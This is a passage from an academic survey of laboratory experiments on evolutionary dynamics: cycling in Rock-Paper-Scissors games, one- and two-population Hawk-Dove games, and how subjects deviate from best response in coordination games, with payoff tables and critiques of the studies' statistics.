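*Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2010) used Rock, Paper, Scissors with an extra strategy, Dumb. Both versions of the game have only one equilibrium, in which half of all choices are Dumb, but it is stable in only one version. In the unstable version, the TASP, which is the average over the Shapley triangle, gives Dumb no weight. In each of twelve sessions, 12 subjects played in random pairs for at least 80 rounds, and their choices were very noisy. The TASP described average play slightly better than Nash equilibrium only in the unstable game with high stakes, and the paper reports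 no cycles.

### Three games and four ways of adjusting

The same authors then dropped Dumb and replaced the random pairs with new software, in the experiment they describe in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*. Their stable game $S$ and unstable game $U_a$ have the payoffs

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 36 & 24 & 66 \\ 96 & 36 & 30 \\ 24 & 96 & 36 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U_a = \begin{pmatrix} 60 & 0 & 66 \\ 72 & 60 & 30 \\ 0 & 72 & 60 \end{pmatrix},$$

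with a row for each of the player's own strategies, in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors. In $S$, a win pays 30 to 60 more than a tie and a loss pays only 6 to 12 less. In $U_a$ these numbers are exchanged, so losses outweigh wins. A third game, $U_b$, is $U_a$ with Rock and Paper in exchanged roles, which makes best responders circle the other way. In all three games the only equilibrium is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and it pays 48.

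Each of the 11 sessions had eight students, who played 25 paid periods of 180 seconds for about $25 each. Subjects earned the payoff of their strategy against the whole group's current mixture instead of meeting one opponent at a time. They saw a triangle of all possible mixtures, coloured by what each mixture would pay at that moment, and clicked on the one they wanted. The game and the way of adjusting changed every five periods, and each combination appeared in six sessions. There were four ways of adjusting:

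- *gradual*: the subject's mixture moves towards the click at a fixed speed and takes 10 seconds to get from one pure strategy to another;
- *instant*: the mixture jumps to the click at once;
- *rounds with mixtures*: subjects choose a mixture in each of 20 rounds of nine seconds;
- *rounds with single strategies*: the same, but without mixtures.

In rounds, the colours showed payoffs against the previous round's choices.

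### Cycles in the stable game too

To detect cycles, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle where nobody uses Paper, and counted how often the group's average mixture crossed it in each direction. Their *cycle rotation index* is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum. It is 1 if every crossing goes from Scissors towards Rock, as best response predicts for $S$ and $U_a$, and −1 if every crossing goes the other way. Wang, Zhu and Xu found two errors in the counting program (*A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, 2013), and the table uses their corrected indices. The distances in the table are root-mean-square distances from the equilibrium.

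| Way of adjusting | Rotation index, $S$ | Rotation index, $U_a$ | Distance, $S$ | Distance, $U_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Instant | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Rounds, mixtures | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Rounds, single strategies | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

All the indices except 0.38 and 0.13 differ significantly from zero. In $U_b$, which subjects played only with gradual adjustment, the index was −0.93, so the cycles reversed direction as the theory predicted.

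With gradual adjustment, groups completed a loop about once every 20 seconds in both $S$ and $U_a$. This agrees with the theory, in which noisy best responders near the equilibrium loop at the same speed in both games. The games differ in whether the loops shrink. Under every method of adjustment, play was significantly further from equilibrium in $U_a$ than in $S$.

The loops in $S$ persisted, although best response predicts that they shrink to nothing. In the continuous treatments they usually got smaller from the first period of a block to the last, but the population was still about 0.10 from equilibrium in the later periods, roughly the distance from (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) to (0.32, 0.18, 0.50).

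Cason and colleagues attribute the remaining cycles to the step size, the fraction of the distance to the current noisy best response that the group moves before it sees new payoffs. They calculate that play by logit agents settles in $S$ only if this fraction is below about 0.3 at a noise level of 5 payoff units, or about 0.1 at a noise level of 2. With larger steps, play cycles in $S$ too, but always closer to the equilibrium than in $U_a$. They rank the four ways of adjusting by step size, from gradual adjustment (smallest) to rounds with single strategies (largest). The observed distances from equilibrium follow this order exactly in $S$ and with one exception in $U_a$. They worked out this part of the theory after seeing the data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a prediction would be.

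Group size also matters. If eight people each independently picked a single strategy with the equilibrium probabilities, chance alone would put the group at a root-mean-square distance of 0.28 from equilibrium in every round. The measured distance in $S$ for rounds with single strategies is 0.30, so almost all of the deviation in that treatment could come from having only eight people, without any cycle.

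### Average play and payoffs

In the stable game, average play was closer to Nash equilibrium than to equal shares in 10 of 12 comparisons, although the data reject both predictions statistically. In the unstable games Nash equilibrium competes with the TASP. For $U_a$, the averages over time were:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 48.0 |
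| TASP | 0.242 | 0.310 | 0.449 | 51.1 |
| Gradual | 0.228 | 0.281 | 0.491 | 49.1 |
| Instant | 0.247 | 0.318 | 0.435 | 49.8 |
| Rounds, mixtures | 0.225 | 0.342 | 0.433 | 49.7 |
| Rounds, single strategies | 0.205 | 0.337 | 0.458 | 50.7 |

The TASP is clearly closer to the average in the last three rows, and also in $U_b$, where subjects played Rock more often than Paper, as the TASP predicts and Nash equilibrium does not. Cason and colleagues conclude that the TASP consistently did better. But for gradual adjustment in $U_a$, the average is about 0.04 from Nash equilibrium and 0.05 from the TASP. This is awkward because they think gradual adjustment is the treatment that best matches the assumptions of evolutionary theory.

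Payoffs make a better test, because the theory predicts a difference that equilibrium rules out. Ties give high payoffs in the unstable games, and play that moves away from the middle produces more of them. In the stable game, wins and losses together give more than ties. Average payoffs were between 47.6 and 48.0 in $S$ and between 48.8 and 50.7 in the unstable games, and for each way of adjusting they were significantly higher in $U_a$ than in $S$. Nash equilibrium would give 48 in every game. Equal shares would give 49.3 in $S$ and 46.7 in $U_a$, the opposite of the observed order. Still, the payoffs for gradual adjustment in both unstable games are closer to 48 than to the TASP's 51.1.

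### Why noisy best response fits better

The loops in the unstable games were always smaller than the Shapley triangle, which is the cycle that exact best response predicts and has a root-mean-square distance from equilibrium of 0.43. The replicator dynamic spirals out to the edge, so it overestimates the loops even more. Noisy best response gives smaller loops than exact best response. In $U_a$, its rest point is unstable only if the noise level is below about 5.6, and just below that level the population circles close to the rest point.

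The noise also helps to explain average play. At a noise level of 5, logit agents in $U_a$ have a rest point at (0.216, 0.281, 0.503). With gradual adjustment the subjects averaged (0.228, 0.281, 0.491), which is closer to this point than to Nash equilibrium or the TASP. In $S$ the rest point is (0.241, 0.285, 0.474), which has less Rock and more Paper than Nash equilibrium, as did average play in all four treatments. This rest point is much closer than Nash equilibrium to average play in rounds, but slightly further than Nash equilibrium from average play in continuous time.

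This is a rough comparison at one noise level, not an estimate. A model with a free noise level and a step size that varies by treatment can fit a wider range of data than a model with neither, and Cason and colleagues did not estimate these two parameters and then use them to predict new data.

The laboratory set-up also supplied some of what the theory assumes. The software enforced inertia in the gradual treatment, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would have changed slowly by themselves. The coloured triangle showed the best reply at every moment and may have prompted subjects to choose it. Cason and colleagues ask whether the cycles depend on the display or on continuous time, but every treatment had the display, so their design can't separate the two.

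### Do cycles need continuous time?

When played in rounds, the stable game showed no significant rotation around the equilibrium, and Cason and colleagues concluded that simultaneous choice produces weak cycles or none. Wang, Zhu and Xu disagree in a comment. The original program sometimes misjudged whether a path had crossed the line, and it ignored paths that began or ended exactly on it. According to them, Cason and colleagues confirmed both errors. Correcting the errors does not by itself change the conclusion, and Wang, Zhu and Xu accept that there is little or no cycling around the Nash equilibrium itself.

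They argue that the groups circled a different point. They moved the starting point of the counting line over the whole triangle and found significant rotation when the shares of Rock and Paper at that point were (0.23, 0.26) for rounds with mixtures and (0.22, 0.40) for rounds with single strategies. They say that these points are close to average play, which would make sense because noisy agents settle away from Nash equilibrium. This is nearly true of the first point, but in rounds with single strategies subjects chose Paper 32% of the time, not 40%.

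A search over many starting points will also turn up some significant results by chance. With only six groups, a result at this level means little more than that all six rotated in the same direction. The rotation is also slight. With single strategies, play crossed the line at (0.22, 0.40) 4.1 times per period in the predicted direction and 3.3 times in the other. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins do not seem to have published a reply.

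Better evidence comes from experiments with more rounds. *Do cycles dissipate when subjects must choose simultaneously?* (2012) takes up a question raised by Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, and finds that cycles persist under simultaneous choice in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors. In *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013) studied 12 groups of six people and measured about 0.029 cycles per round, or one every 34 rounds. A logit model with noise could explain this frequency.

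Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*. They formed 60 groups of six students, who played 300 rounds in random pairs and after each round saw only the result of their own match. A loss paid 0, a tie 1 and a win 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. They excluded one group whose members hardly ever changed strategy. At every win payoff, the other groups rotated in the predicted direction, at average speeds between 0.018 and 0.031 cycles per round, or about five to nine loops over the 300 rounds. The rotation was slightly faster in the second half than in the first, so it wasn't dying out.

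Subjects were likely to repeat a choice that had won. When the win payoff was at least 2, those who had lost were most likely to switch to whatever would have beaten their opponent. If Rock is slightly too common in a group, Paper players win more often and stay with Paper, while Scissors players lose more often and move to Paper, so Paper becomes common next. Wang, Xu and Zhou used the measured frequencies of these responses to calculate cycle speeds between 0.017 and 0.035, close to the observed ones. A model in which each player's choice depends only on their own previous choice gives speeds near zero. A group can therefore cycle even when its players have neither information about its current mixture nor a coloured triangle.

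### Direction and size are different evidence

When a win pays 100, the equal split strongly attracts play under most of the dynamics in this literature, but the groups still circled it. A small group can cycle permanently around a stable equilibrium because six people almost never stay evenly split for long. Each time chance moves the group away from the middle, the players' responses bring it back along a spiral that always turns the same way. The rotation shows that people respond to payoffs, but we need to know how far they go from the equilibrium to tell whether it is stable.

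Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues (2015), in *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, measured this distance directly. They ran 30 sessions of 12 subjects, each of whom played against all the others for 100 rounds. A loss paid 0, a tie paid 1, and a win paid 1.1, 2 or 4, depending on the game. The equal split is the only equilibrium in all three games. It is unstable when a win pays 1.1 and evolutionarily stable when a win pays 4. The game in which a win pays 2 is the standard one.

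Distance from equilibrium is the number of subjects who would have to change their choice to make the split four, four and four. If all 12 subjects randomized independently at equilibrium, the average distance over a session would be 1.9 and would lie between 1.70 and 2.11 in 95% of sessions. The average was above that range in nine of the ten sessions with a win payoff of 1.1. In the other 20 sessions, it was within the range in 19 and below it in one. This is a cleaner test than comparing the average distance with zero, because it allows for the randomness of a small group.

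Because the groups might not have had time to find the equilibrium, Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the rounds after a group first reached a perfectly even split, and then using only the last 50 rounds. Both times, the distance from equilibrium was still larger in the unstable game.

Subjects saw how many people had chosen each strategy in half the sessions, and only their own payoff and the group's average in the other half. The result for distance was the same in both. In the sessions with payoffs only, subjects were 14 percentage points more likely to repeat a strategy if it had earned more than the average, and each strategy tended to become common after the strategy it beats.

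Play in the standard game resembled play in the stable one. This fits noisy best response, under which play in the standard game moves toward the equal split, but not the replicator dynamic, under which it would keep circling.

### Cycles in prices

*Eigenmanifold in Game* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses price-setting experiments from 2021 and 2026, in which subjects chose from a continuous range. The range was divided into intervals, and the net flow between each pair was measured. In one treatment of the 2026 experiment, prices mostly fell in small steps and occasionally jumped up. In another, with a different value of one parameter, they rose gradually and sometimes fell sharply. A replicator equation linearized at the Nash equilibrium predicts this reversal without any fitted parameters.

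The statistical support is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues regress the measured flows on predicted patterns and report p-values that fall to $10^{-80}$ and below as they divide the range into more intervals. With 100 intervals there are 4,950 flows, but they all come from the same subjects and are not independent, so using more intervals adds data points to the regression without adding evidence.

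They also say that the predicted flow patterns hardly differ between the common dynamics, so a good match confirms the direction and location of the cycles but gives little evidence about which revision protocol people use. They fairly complain that each experiment tends to have its own model and its own measure of cycling, which makes results hard to compare.

Wang, Shan and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory in Zhejiang, used methods from control theory to try to influence which equilibrium a group reaches. In *Human game experiment to verify the equilibrium selection controlled by design*, they report that the cycles and the speed of convergence were as predicted.

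### Attackers and defenders

In Rock-Paper-Scissors experiments, the stability criteria and the dynamics mostly agree about which games should keep play far from equilibrium. Stephenson (2018), in *Coordination and Evolutionary Dynamics*, designed games in which they disagree. Attackers choose one of two targets and defenders choose one to defend. Attackers want to hit the undefended target, and defenders want to be where the attack comes. Members of each group also gain by choosing the same target as the rest of their group. If $a$ and $d$ are the shares of attackers and defenders who choose target 1, the payoffs to target 1 are

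$$M(1-d) + Ca \ \text{ for attackers}, \qquad Ma + Cd \ \text{ for defenders},$$

and those to target 2 are the same with $a$ and $d$ replaced by $1-a$ and $1-d$. $M$ is the strength of the conflict and $C$ that of the coordination. As long as $M$ is larger than $C$, the only equilibrium is an even split in both groups. Logit equilibrium is the same even split, as is the time average of the Shapley polygon.

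Stephenson set $(M, C)$, in dollars per minute, to (5, 0), (4.8, 0.2) and (2.6, 2.4), so that every subject earns $2.50 per minute at equilibrium. Under the usual stability criteria, the equilibrium is neutrally stable without coordination and strictly unstable with any positive amount of it. The criteria therefore predict that play strays further from equilibrium in both games with coordination than in the game without it.

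The dynamics also predict how far play strays from equilibrium. Under best response with weak coordination, the population ends up on a loop where neither group gets more than about 4 percentage points from an even split. With strong coordination, each group swings to nearly 100% on one target and back. For logit agents, the even split attracts nearby play if the noise level is above $C/2$, which is 0.1 for weak coordination and 1.2 for strong coordination. At any noise level between these two values, nearby play converges to the even split under weak coordination but cycles under strong coordination.

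Stephenson ran six sessions, two for each game, with 10 attackers and 10 defenders per session. Subjects played eight 40-second periods and could change their mixture at any time. The screen showed the current payoff of each of the two targets, but not what anyone else was doing.

| Coordination | Average distance from equilibrium | Distance predicted by fitted logit | Rotation index |
|---|---|---|---|
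| None | 0.067 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Weak | 0.071 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Strong | 0.226 | 0.411 | 0.94 |

Only strong coordination moved play significantly further from equilibrium, and the difference between weak coordination and none was far from significant. The dynamics predict this pattern, but the stability criteria do not. Play rotated in all three games, including those where logit predicts that it settles, as one would expect from small groups near a stable equilibrium.

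The fitted noise level was 0.60, between the two thresholds. The fitted model puts the games in the right order but predicts almost twice the measured distance for strong coordination. The short periods may explain part of this gap, because each average covers all 40 seconds, including any time the groups took to move away from the middle. Stephenson treats each period as an observation, but the 16 periods in each game come from only two groups of people. The difference between 0.07 and 0.23 is large enough to be convincing, but two groups per game are too few to detect a small difference between no coordination and weak coordination.

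Subjects often switched to the target that paid less. The logit rule allows such switches, but best response and the Smith rule do not. Under the fitted logit rule, a reviser choosing between two targets picks the lower-paying one 16% of the time when their payoffs differ by $1 per minute and 30% of the time when they differ by 50 cents per minute. Stephenson suggests that models in which agents switch only to better-paid strategies may therefore describe people poorly, and that long-run behaviour may often not be a Nash equilibrium.

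Some of these switches may have been based on forecasts rather than made by mistake. A subject who watched the two payoffs rise and fall in turn could learn to move just before the other target became the better one. The logit rule would count such a switch as noise because it compares only current payoffs, and none of the myopic protocols allows for forecasting. An experimenter could separate forecasts from mistakes by checking whether subjects switched to the worse target mainly when its payoff was already rising.

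## Laboratory games with several equilibria

When a game has several equilibria, a theory of revision has to predict both whether a group will settle and where. In Hawk-Dove, the prediction depends on how players are matched. Players matched within a single population should reach the mixed equilibrium, but if they are matched across two populations, one population should settle on Hawk and the other on Dove. An experimenter can therefore change the prediction without changing the payoffs.

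### One population or two

In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) had subjects play a game in which a Hawk got 15 against a Dove and 0 against another Hawk, while a Dove got 3 against a Hawk and 9 against another Dove. When a share $s$ of a player's opponents are Hawks, a Hawk earns $6 - 9s$ more than a Dove. The two strategies earn the same when two thirds of opponents are Hawks, and everyone then earns 5. When two separate populations play against each other, there are two further equilibria, in which one population plays only Hawk and earns 15 while the other plays only Dove and earns 3.

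Suppose that 70% of population 1 and 63% of population 2 are Hawks. Members of population 1 meet only members of population 2, so Hawk earns them 0.33 more than Dove. Members of population 2 meet only members of population 1, so Hawk earns them 0.30 less. Hawks therefore become more common in population 1 and less common in population 2, which widens the gap. In a single population, everyone would face the same 66.5% Hawks, and the gap would not widen in this way. Under the replicator dynamic, if both populations deviate from the mixed equilibrium by the same small amount, the deviation shrinks at rate 2, while a small difference between them grows at rate 2. The populations move in the same directions under any rule by which the strategy with the higher payoff gains users in each population, so the experiment tests these rules as a group and can't distinguish between them.

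Seven of the eight sessions had 12 students and one had 10. Students played 20 two-minute periods, in which they could switch strategies at any time and saw their payoffs and their opponents' average choice change on the screen. For ten periods each student played against everyone else, and for the other ten only against the other half of the group. Half the sessions had the reverse order. Students knew about both arrangements but not which one was in force.

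| At the end of a period | One population, predicted | One population, observed | Two populations, predicted | Two populations, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the halves' Hawk shares | 0.21 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Payoffs, as a share of the highest possible total | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

The predicted gap of 0.21 in a single population comes from chance, because two groups of six people who each play Hawk with probability two thirds rarely have exactly the same Hawk share. In a single population, the average Hawk share reached two thirds within seconds and stayed there. With two populations, it jumped to two thirds or more and then fell about halfway to the predicted one half. Oprea and colleagues suggest that the early jump is a kind of vendetta in which both sides hold out for the better role, and that it fades because it keeps costing them money.

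The two populations had not fully separated after two minutes, but the gap between them was still growing. Earlier experiments with fewer rounds had produced hardly any separation. Oprea and colleagues report that in Friedman's 1996 experiments, which had 10 to 16 rounds per game, play between two populations stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81% of cases and came within one player of the predicted pure equilibrium in only 14%.

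The starting point should also determine which population becomes the hawkish one. If one population starts above two thirds Hawks and the other below, every rule that favors the better-paid strategy makes the first population the hawkish one. Each period began with randomly assigned actions, so the experimenters could check this. When the random start favored the previous period's outcome, the groups returned to that outcome about 90% of the time. When it favored the other equilibrium, they reached each equilibrium about equally often. When both populations started above two thirds, or both below, they usually returned to the previous outcome. The result therefore depended on the starting point and on something that rules based on current payoffs leave out. Subjects may have remembered which role they had played before, or one population may have contained more aggressive people.

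In a single population, average play was almost exactly at equilibrium, but only about 60% of choices were best responses. Near the mixed equilibrium the strategies pay nearly the same, so subjects had little incentive to choose the better one. With two populations, this incentive grew as the populations separated, and the rate of best responses rose to about 80%. Many subjects also specialized in one strategy instead of mixing, as in Nash's mass-action interpretation of a mixed equilibrium.

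### A mixture of both arrangements

Real groups often deal with insiders and outsiders at once, as when village traders bargain with neighbors and with visitors. Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, gave encounters with the other group a weight $\kappa$ and encounters within the group a weight $1-\kappa$. With the same payoffs as before, and Hawk shares $x$ and $y$ in the two groups, Hawk pays members of the first group

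$$6 - 9\big[(1-\kappa)x + \kappa y\big]$$

more than Dove. Near the mixed equilibrium, the replicator dynamic makes the gap between the groups grow at the rate $2(2\kappa - 1)$. Below a weight of one half the gap closes, and above it the gap opens.

When $\kappa$ is just above one half, one group plays only Hawk and the other mixes, an outcome that neither of the two pure arrangements can produce. At $\kappa = 0.6$, if one sixth of the mixing group plays Hawk, its members face two thirds Hawks overall and are indifferent between the two strategies. Once $\kappa$ exceeds two thirds, the all-Hawk group alone exposes the other group to more than two thirds Hawks, so everyone in the other group does better as a Dove.

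Each of six sessions had 24 subjects, split into two groups of 12. They played for 210 seconds at each of six values of $\kappa$, in random order, with the groups redrawn each time. The table gives the gap between the two groups' Hawk shares over the last minute.

| Weight on the other group | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.13 to 0.65, average 0.29 |
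| 0.8 | 1 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | average 0.93 |

The change of regime clearly occurred. In all six sessions, the gap between the groups was larger at 0.6 than at 0.4, and larger again at 0.8. But the groups separated later and less sharply than the replicator dynamic predicts. In three sessions the gap at 0.6 was only about 0.15, roughly what chance alone would produce at any one moment between two groups of 12.

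Most of the shortfall at weights of 0.8 and 1 came from the dovish group, where up to almost 20% kept playing Hawk. In some sessions at 0.8, the groups exchanged roles several times. Benndorf and colleagues think some Doves saw that their group was heading for the lowest payoff and tried to push play towards the other equilibrium. A simpler reason may also be that players make mistakes more often when they lose less by them. When the groups have fully separated at a weight of 1, a Dove who switches loses 3 and a Hawk who switches loses 6, so mistakes would be more common among Doves.

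### Where noisy best response fits better

Benndorf and Martinez-Martinez (2017), in *Perturbed Best Response Dynamics in a Hawk-Dove Game*, reanalyzed these data with logit, which moves each of the replicator's predictions in the right direction. Mistakes move the mixed rest point from two thirds Hawks towards one half, and the observed share of Hawks averaged 58% over the three lowest weights. With mistakes, the separation also starts only at a weight above one half and is less extreme, and the observed gap was smaller at a weight of 0.8 than at 1.

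The logit model has more trouble matching the sizes of these effects. The noise level that fits all the sessions best is 0.40 payoff units. At that level the groups should start to separate at a weight just under 0.6 and differ by 0.28 at 0.6, close to the observed average of 0.29. But the mixed rest point should then have 64% Hawks, and the observed share was 58%. To get 58%, the noise level would have to be about 2.2, and with that much noise logit agents wouldn't separate even at a weight of 1, where the observed gap was 0.93. So something other than logit mistakes must have lowered the Hawk share. It may be particular to these sessions, because Oprea's single populations, with the same payoffs, averaged two thirds Hawks.

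Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) extended the design to 48 games with two strategies. Most of the results agreed with the replicator dynamic, and play ended further from the predicted state when that state attracted nearby paths only weakly. Steady noise should produce this pattern, because play returns slowly to a weakly attracting state after each disturbance.

All these subjects saw what their strategy earned against the whole relevant group. *Stable mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under best experienced payoff dynamics* (Arigapudi and Heller, 2025) shows that two populations can settle at mixed states if agents judge each strategy from a few trials. Friedman found that play settles more clearly when subjects face the group average than when they meet in random pairs, which also suggests that what people observe about payoffs affects how play settles. A direct test would have to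 hide the group average and let people learn from single encounters for a long time.

### Minimum-effort games

The minimum-effort game is the best-known laboratory example of a group stuck at a worse equilibrium when better ones exist. Each member chooses an effort level and receives a benefit that rises with the lowest effort in the group, minus the cost of their own effort.

Suppose players choose high or low effort, high effort costs 1, and everyone gets 2 if all choose high and 0 otherwise. If each of the others chooses high with probability $q$, then high effort is worthwhile in a group of $n$ when $q^{\,n-1} > \tfrac12$. This requires $q$ to exceed 50% in a pair and 95% in a group of 15. If everyone in the group of 15 has been choosing high and one person chooses low by mistake, low effort becomes the best response for the other 14. The group can leave the low equilibrium only if at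 least 14 people choose high at once.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found in 1990 that groups above a certain size consistently ended at the inefficient equilibrium. Lim and Neary call the result robust but point out that it reveals little about how people revise their strategies, because best response leads to the same equilibrium whether deviations are uniform, payoff-dependent or intentional. They wanted a game in which these models make different predictions.

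### The Language Game

In the Language Game, two groups with opposed preferences choose between two actions, $a$ and $b$, and everyone plays against all the others. In the first version, the 11 members of group A get 0.57 for each match on $a$ and 0.43 for each match on $b$, while the nine members of group B get 0.33 and 0.67. Each player's payoff is the average over the 19 others. Everyone choosing $a$ is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing $b$. Each group choosing its preferred action is also an equilibrium, but in this version both groups then earn less than they would if everyone chose the same action.

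The game had three versions, with groups of 11 and 9, 12 and 8, and 15 and 5. Four sessions of 20 students played each version for 200 rounds. After every round, the students saw their own earnings and how many people had chosen each action. They had ten seconds for most decisions. More than 92% of choices were best responses to the previous round.

The sessions moved from one equilibrium's basin of attraction to another between 5 and 27 times, whereas without deviations each would have stayed at the first equilibrium it reached. These moves were easy because they took few mistakes. In the first version, mistakes by three people are enough to take the group out of the divided equilibrium, compared with seven to leave everyone-on-$a$ and nine to leave everyone-on-$b$. Subjects deviated in 10.8% of their choices there, or about twice per round in a group of 20.

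Most groups ended with everyone playing $b$ in the first version and $a$ in the other two. These are the stochastically stable equilibria if mistakes are uniform. Logit mistakes would select $b$ in the third version, and intentional deviations would select $b$ in all three. The outcomes are only weak support for uniform mistakes, because there are only three versions and 200 rounds are not the long run. The individual choices also contradict uniform mistakes.

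### Who deviated, and when

If mistakes were uniform, they would be equally common in both groups. When $a$ was the best response in the first version, members of group A deviated 2.3% of the time and members of group B 20.9%. In all three versions, the group that disliked an action was far more likely to deviate when that action was the best response. Lim and Neary conclude that people deviated on purpose, to move the population towards the convention they preferred.

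Payoff-dependent mistakes would produce some of this difference, because the group that dislikes the convention also loses less by leaving it. When everyone plays $a$, a member of A who deviates loses 0.57, while a member of B loses only 0.33. A logit rule that fits the 2.3% for group A would give about 10% to 14% for group B, depending on how many others have already deviated. Payoffs can therefore explain roughly half of the 20.9%, but not the rest.

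Repeated deviations are the better evidence that subjects deviated on purpose. A subject who had just deviated did so again about half the time, while a subject who had just played a best response deviated 3% to 4% of the time. In exit surveys, some subjects said they had deviated to show the others they were unhappy with the current convention. Some of the repetition could have less deliberate causes, since the software repeated the previous choice of anyone who ran out of time, and a few stubborn people who always deviate would produce the same pattern.

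Lim and Neary also report that deviations became rarer when the best response paid more but did not depend on what the deviation itself paid. Logit requires the deviation rate to depend on both payoffs. The effect of the best response's payoff is statistically significant in only four of the 12 sessions, three of them in the version with groups of 15 and 5. The effects of the two payoffs are also hard to separate in this game. For a member of a given group facing a given convention, both payoffs depend only on how many others follow the convention. As that number rises, the payoff to following it rises and the payoff to deviating falls linearly. Only comparisons between groups or between conventions can distinguish the effects, and the groups differ in other ways too.

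Deviations also became less frequent over the 200 rounds, which none of the three standard models predicts. If the decline continues, the models' long-run predictions would not apply.

### Neighbors on a circle

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, disagree with Lim and Neary about whether payoffs affect deviations. In their network experiment, 96% of choices were best responses, and subjects deviated less often when they would lose more by it. Mäs and Nax found little evidence that deviations cluster in time, but clear differences between individuals and some signs of trial and error. Lim and Neary note two differences in design. Subjects in the network experiment knew neither the network nor the others' payoffs, and half the treatments had only six possible payoffs, which makes an effect of payoffs harder to detect. The second difference can't explain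 the disagreement, because Mäs and Nax did detect an effect.

Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, show how much random deviations from best response can change the outcome. They placed 20 people on a circle, each linked to the two nearest people on either side. Subjects earned 1 for each of these four neighbors who chose the same color, plus a bonus for choosing their own preferred color. People who preferred red alternated around the circle with people who preferred blue. If everyone starts with their preferred color, each person matches two neighbors and nobody gains by switching, so the colors stay mixed as long as everyone best responds without mistakes.

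With a bonus of 1, two deviations can start a cascade. Suppose the blue-preferring people on either side of a red-preferring one both switch to red. The next blue-preferring person along the circle now has three red neighbors, so red pays 3 and blue pays 2. That person switches, then the next one, until the whole circle is red. With a bonus of 3, blue would still pay 4 against 3 for red, so the cascade would not start.

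Three groups played each version for 150 rounds. With a bonus of 1, every group soon agreed on one color, and with a bonus of 3, every group stayed mixed. A theory that described 96% of the choices correctly predicted the wrong outcome in one version, but logit fitted to the choices predicts both outcomes. It puts the chance of a deviation at about 18% when the deviation loses 1, 1.1% when it loses 3 and 0.06% when it loses 5. With the smaller bonus, leaving the mixed pattern loses 1, but leaving the common color afterwards loses 3 or 5. Deviations are therefore frequent in the mixed pattern, where they can move the group to a common color, and too rare after that to move it away again.

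Some deviations still looked deliberate. One subject kept choosing the preferred color against the majority, and another deviated repeatedly after a norm had formed, apparently to break it. In a second study, Mäs and Helbing linked people only to neighbors with the opposite preference. They conclude that patterned deviations can lead to very different outcomes than random deviations.

### Measured deviations and the three models

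In the experiments in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* (2018), subjects deviated less when deviating was costly and also showed an intentional bias, which suggests that the two effects combine. The table compares the main patterns with the models.

| Pattern | Uniform mistakes | Logit mistakes | Intentional deviations | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costlier deviations are rarer | No | Yes | Not in the standard version | Mäs and Nax, Mäs and Helbing, the 2018 experiments; mixed evidence in Lim and Neary |
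| The group that dislikes a convention deviates more | No | Yes | Yes | Lim and Neary |
| The same people deviate again in the next round | No | No | Yes, if they want to send a signal | Lim and Neary; little sign of it in Mäs and Nax |
| Deviations become rarer with time | No | No | No | Lim and Neary |

Uniform mistakes fit none of these patterns, although the best-known long-run predictions are based on them. Bergin and Lipman's objection, that the equilibrium selected depends on how mistake rates vary between states, therefore applies to real subjects. Logit captures the effect of payoff losses on mistakes but treats people who want to change the convention as merely careless. *Overcoming Coordination Failure in a Critical Mass Game* (Masiliūnas, 2017) gives evidence that leading others matters. In groups stuck at a bad equilibrium, members could pay to disclose their actions to other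 members. No group escaped when disclosure was expensive, and half did when it was cheap, whereas a uniform mistake rate would not depend on whether others can see the actions.

### What a high rate of best responses means

Best-response rates of 92% and 96% do not show that people follow the best-response rule. Once a group has settled on a convention, repeating one's last choice, copying the majority and best responding all lead to the same choice. These rules lead to different choices only while a convention is changing, and those rounds are a small part of the data. In one-population Hawk-Dove, where players never have a strong reason to choose either strategy, the rate was 60%.

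The designs also favored best response. Mäs and Helbing showed subjects their neighbors' last choices but not their payoffs, so that nobody could imitate successful people. Lim and Neary acknowledge that their time limit and limited feedback may have pushed subjects towards myopic choices. These experiments therefore measure how people deviate from best response in settings that favor it, not whether people would rather imitate when they have the information to do so.

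Other coordination experiments find less support for myopic best response. In Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), *Coordination on Networks*, subjects did not follow the rule in its pure form. Simulations had predicted that tightly clustered networks would reach the efficient convention more often than random ones, but the laboratory groups showed no such difference. The simulations matched the laboratory results only after the researchers gave the simulated agents the rule that subjects used. In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games*, experienced subjects coordinated on the equilibrium with the higher payoff even though it was risk dominated. The network did not affect how likely inexperienced groups were to reach that equilibrium. Subjects' reactions to deviations also cast doubt on the idea that noise favors the risk-dominant equilibrium. Experienced players may expect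 others to aim for the better outcome, an expectation that a myopic agent cannot form.

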